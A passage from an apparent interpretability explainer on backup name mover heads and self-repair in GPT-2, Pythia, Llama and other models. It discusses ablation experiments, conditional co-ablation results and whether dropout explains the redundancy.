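| GPT-2 large | 36 | 21.8, 22.0, 23.13, 26.14, 27.17 |
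| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 35.17, 36.17, 38.12, 39.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 8.2, 8.10, 9.4, 10.7 |

Head 10.7 in Pythia-160M is unrelated to head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. The results for GPT-2 large and XL are preliminary and come from path patching to the logits only. In GPT-2 large, five of the ten most important heads for IOI were also among the top ten for Colored Objects. In GPT-2 XL none were, although several of its IOI heads still copied colors. Merullo and colleagues suggest that two tasks are less likely to use exactly the same heads in larger models because these models have more routes through the network.

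If a larger model still predicts "Mary" after a researcher removes its known name movers, the researcher may have missed some movers that were active all along. Identifying backups would therefore require comparing each remaining head's contribution before and after the removal.

The weights can supply candidates for such a search. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classifies heads by what their weights would make them write. In GPT-2 small, the method picked out all three primary name movers and 21 other name-copying heads. Six of those 21 are on the list of eight backups and 15 are not, so the ability to copy names is only loosely connected to being a backup. In GPT-2 medium, the method picked out all the movers that Merullo and colleagues had found, plus 31 other heads. About nine of these would be backups if the share were the same as in GPT-2 small,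 but there is no particular reason to expect that.

### Self-repair in larger models

The best evidence that self-repair is widespread comes from experiments on ordinary text. In models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output on unrelated text. They measured repair on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. On average, the models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, though the amount of repair varied greatly.

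Some of this repair comes from the final normalization rather than from backup heads. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found repair when they ablated last-layer heads in Pythia-1B. Across models, they estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100% to control extreme values, and treat the average as a rough indication.

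MLP neurons account for some of the remaining compensation. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a word's logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A similar effect occurs when a negative name mover has less to suppress.

When head 30.8 in Llama-7B was ablated, in over 40% of cases the most helpful of the final MLP's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect by itself. But the helpful neurons change with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens where the final MLP repaired most. In the IOI circuit, by contrast, the same few heads respond across many prompts.

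Two other studies examined facts instead of names. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers during factual recall and found that another attention layer could compensate. Ahmad and colleagues ran their true/false task, but not the IOI task, in four models about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 small, so their results don't show whether those models have backup name movers.

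### The test on eight models

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports success on eight models outside the GPT-2 family, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The experiment concerned induction heads, so it does not show that these models have backup name movers.

For each model, Gong and colleagues found the four strongest induction heads and used their method to choose ten more heads. They removed all 14 and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token dropped on repeated sequences of tokens. They divided this drop by the drop from removing the same four heads and ten random ones. A score above 1 means the ten chosen heads mattered more than the random ones. The table also gives scores for two other ways of choosing the ten.

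| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Largest effect in the intact model | Next-strongest induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.46 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.89 | 3.82 | 1.84 |

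The method beats random choice in all eight models and beats taking the next-strongest induction heads in five. The result for Qwen differs greatly from the others.

Even for induction, these scores don't establish that any head took over. Suppose removing the four main heads lowers performance by 1 point, and removing the ten chosen heads lowers it by 2 points whether or not the four are present. Removing all 14 then lowers it by 3 points. If removing the random heads has no effect, the score is 3, although no head has changed what it does. Ruling this out would also require removing the ten heads from the intact model on the same test sequences. The method does choose heads whose effect grew on its calibration sequences, but the final score doesn't measure that growth. Heads chosen only for their effect in the intact model do better in three of the eight models.

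Rushing and Nanda note informally that induction heads don't seem to be repaired. Both results can be true, because a model may have many induction heads that work at once without compensating for one another.

### What happens when the movers are removed?

McDougall and colleagues ran the more relevant experiment, removing name movers in models other than GPT-2 small. They describe this work as preliminary and give one example, from Stanford GPT-2 Small E, a version of GPT-2 small that Stanford researchers trained from scratch. After the removal, one of the model's later heads suppressed the correct name less.

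This looks like the response of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. However, those heads attend mainly to "Mary" in the intact model, while the Stanford head attended equally to "Mary" and the second "John". McDougall and colleagues therefore distinguish it from the copy suppression heads they had studied.

The result is evidence of self-repair in the IOI task in a second model, but the head did not take over any copying. It may not even have increased the logit difference, because if its suppression of "John" weakened as much as its suppression of "Mary", both logits would rise equally. McDougall and colleagues give no figures for the change and don't report whether other heads copied "Mary" more strongly.

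They also looked for copy suppression in other models. In GPT-2 medium, their test of the weights identified two of the three heads that most oppose the right answer in the IOI task. These heads might compensate for the loss of the movers by suppressing "Mary" less. Head 19.1 is less likely to do so, because Merullo and colleagues found that its attention depends mainly on heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, none of which they list as a mover, and it already works against "John".

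GPT-2 medium would be a good place to look for backups, since its movers are known and 31 candidates can be identified from its weights. The movers are spread over at least six layers, so a late mover such as 19.15 can respond to the loss of 14.14, much as 10.0 responds to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small. Removing only the earliest movers might therefore show that the later ones act as their backups.

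Conditional co-ablation takes little compute, even on larger models. In a timing test, Gong and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 medium in 39 seconds with 48 prompts on one GPU, and on Llama-3.1-8B in six minutes. To look for backup name movers in Llama, researchers would first have to identify the name movers to remove.

### Did dropout produce the backups?

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small has backups because its training used dropout. A model that depends on a single component does badly whenever dropout disables that component, so training should favor some redundancy. If this were the only source of self-repair, models trained without dropout should show none.

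Dropout is not necessary for self-repair in general. McGrath and colleagues found that layers compensated for one another even in models trained without any form of dropout. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout.

Dropout could still have produced the backups in GPT-2 small, or strengthened a response that would have existed anyway. Part of the repair in Pythia comes from normalization and from neurons that stop subtracting, neither of which requires a spare component. The experiments on factual recall show one layer compensating for another, but they don't involve heads taking over name copying.

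McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia models too, but it was weaker than in GPT-2 small. The difference could come from dropout or from how the models represent words, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to represent words at the input and to compute logits at the output, while Pythia uses separate matrices. McDougall and colleagues suggest that a shared matrix could encourage negative heads, because it tends to make a model predict the current word again.

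Dropout also differs somewhat from the knockout that revealed the backups. As a simplified illustration, suppose dropout disabled each of the three primaries independently one time in ten (real dropout silences individual units). Exactly one would be missing in about 24% of cases, and all three in only 0.1%, so training would mostly favor compensating for the loss of one primary. But a head that responds in proportion to the missing signal would compensate for both kinds of loss, and most of the backups that respond measurably seem to work roughly this way. The rarity of a triple failure is therefore not a strong objection to Wang and colleagues' guess.

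Rushing and Nanda offer an explanation that doesn't need dropout. Under their "iterative inference" hypothesis, many components each improve the model's prediction a little, and several can do the same job. The first head that can copy the name does so, and its output reduces the need for later heads to copy it. If a researcher removes the first head, the signal that a name is needed remains, and a later head responds to it.

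Two of their observations in GPT-2 small fit this hypothesis. The backups sometimes move names in more general text even when nothing has been removed. The backups also start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the primaries normally read, which shows that the signal to copy is present before the primaries act. In GPT-2 medium, the researchers found that head 21.1 contributes less when they add three times its own output to the stream it reads. A head would behave this way if it did less once its task was done.

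Rushing and Nanda point out that the hypothesis, which describes a series of small improvements, doesn't easily explain the distinct stages of the circuit that the S-inhibition heads belong to. The hypothesis also doesn't rule out dropout as a cause, because it describes how the heads behave after training, not why they came to behave that way.

Dropout is less necessary to explain why the backup heads exist, because they also perform other tasks in other text. Head 10.2 copies digits and head 10.10 completes acronyms, so both would have been useful during training even without a need for backups. Dropout might still explain why they respond to the primary name movers as they do.

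A direct test would be to train several copies of GPT-2 small with dropout and several without, keeping the data and the rest of the design the same, then find and remove the name movers in each copy and measure how much more strongly the remaining heads copy "Mary". Several copies of each kind are needed because the head in the Stanford model suggests that the details of the repair can vary between training runs. If the increase were just as large without dropout, Wang and colleagues' guess would be wrong for this circuit as well.
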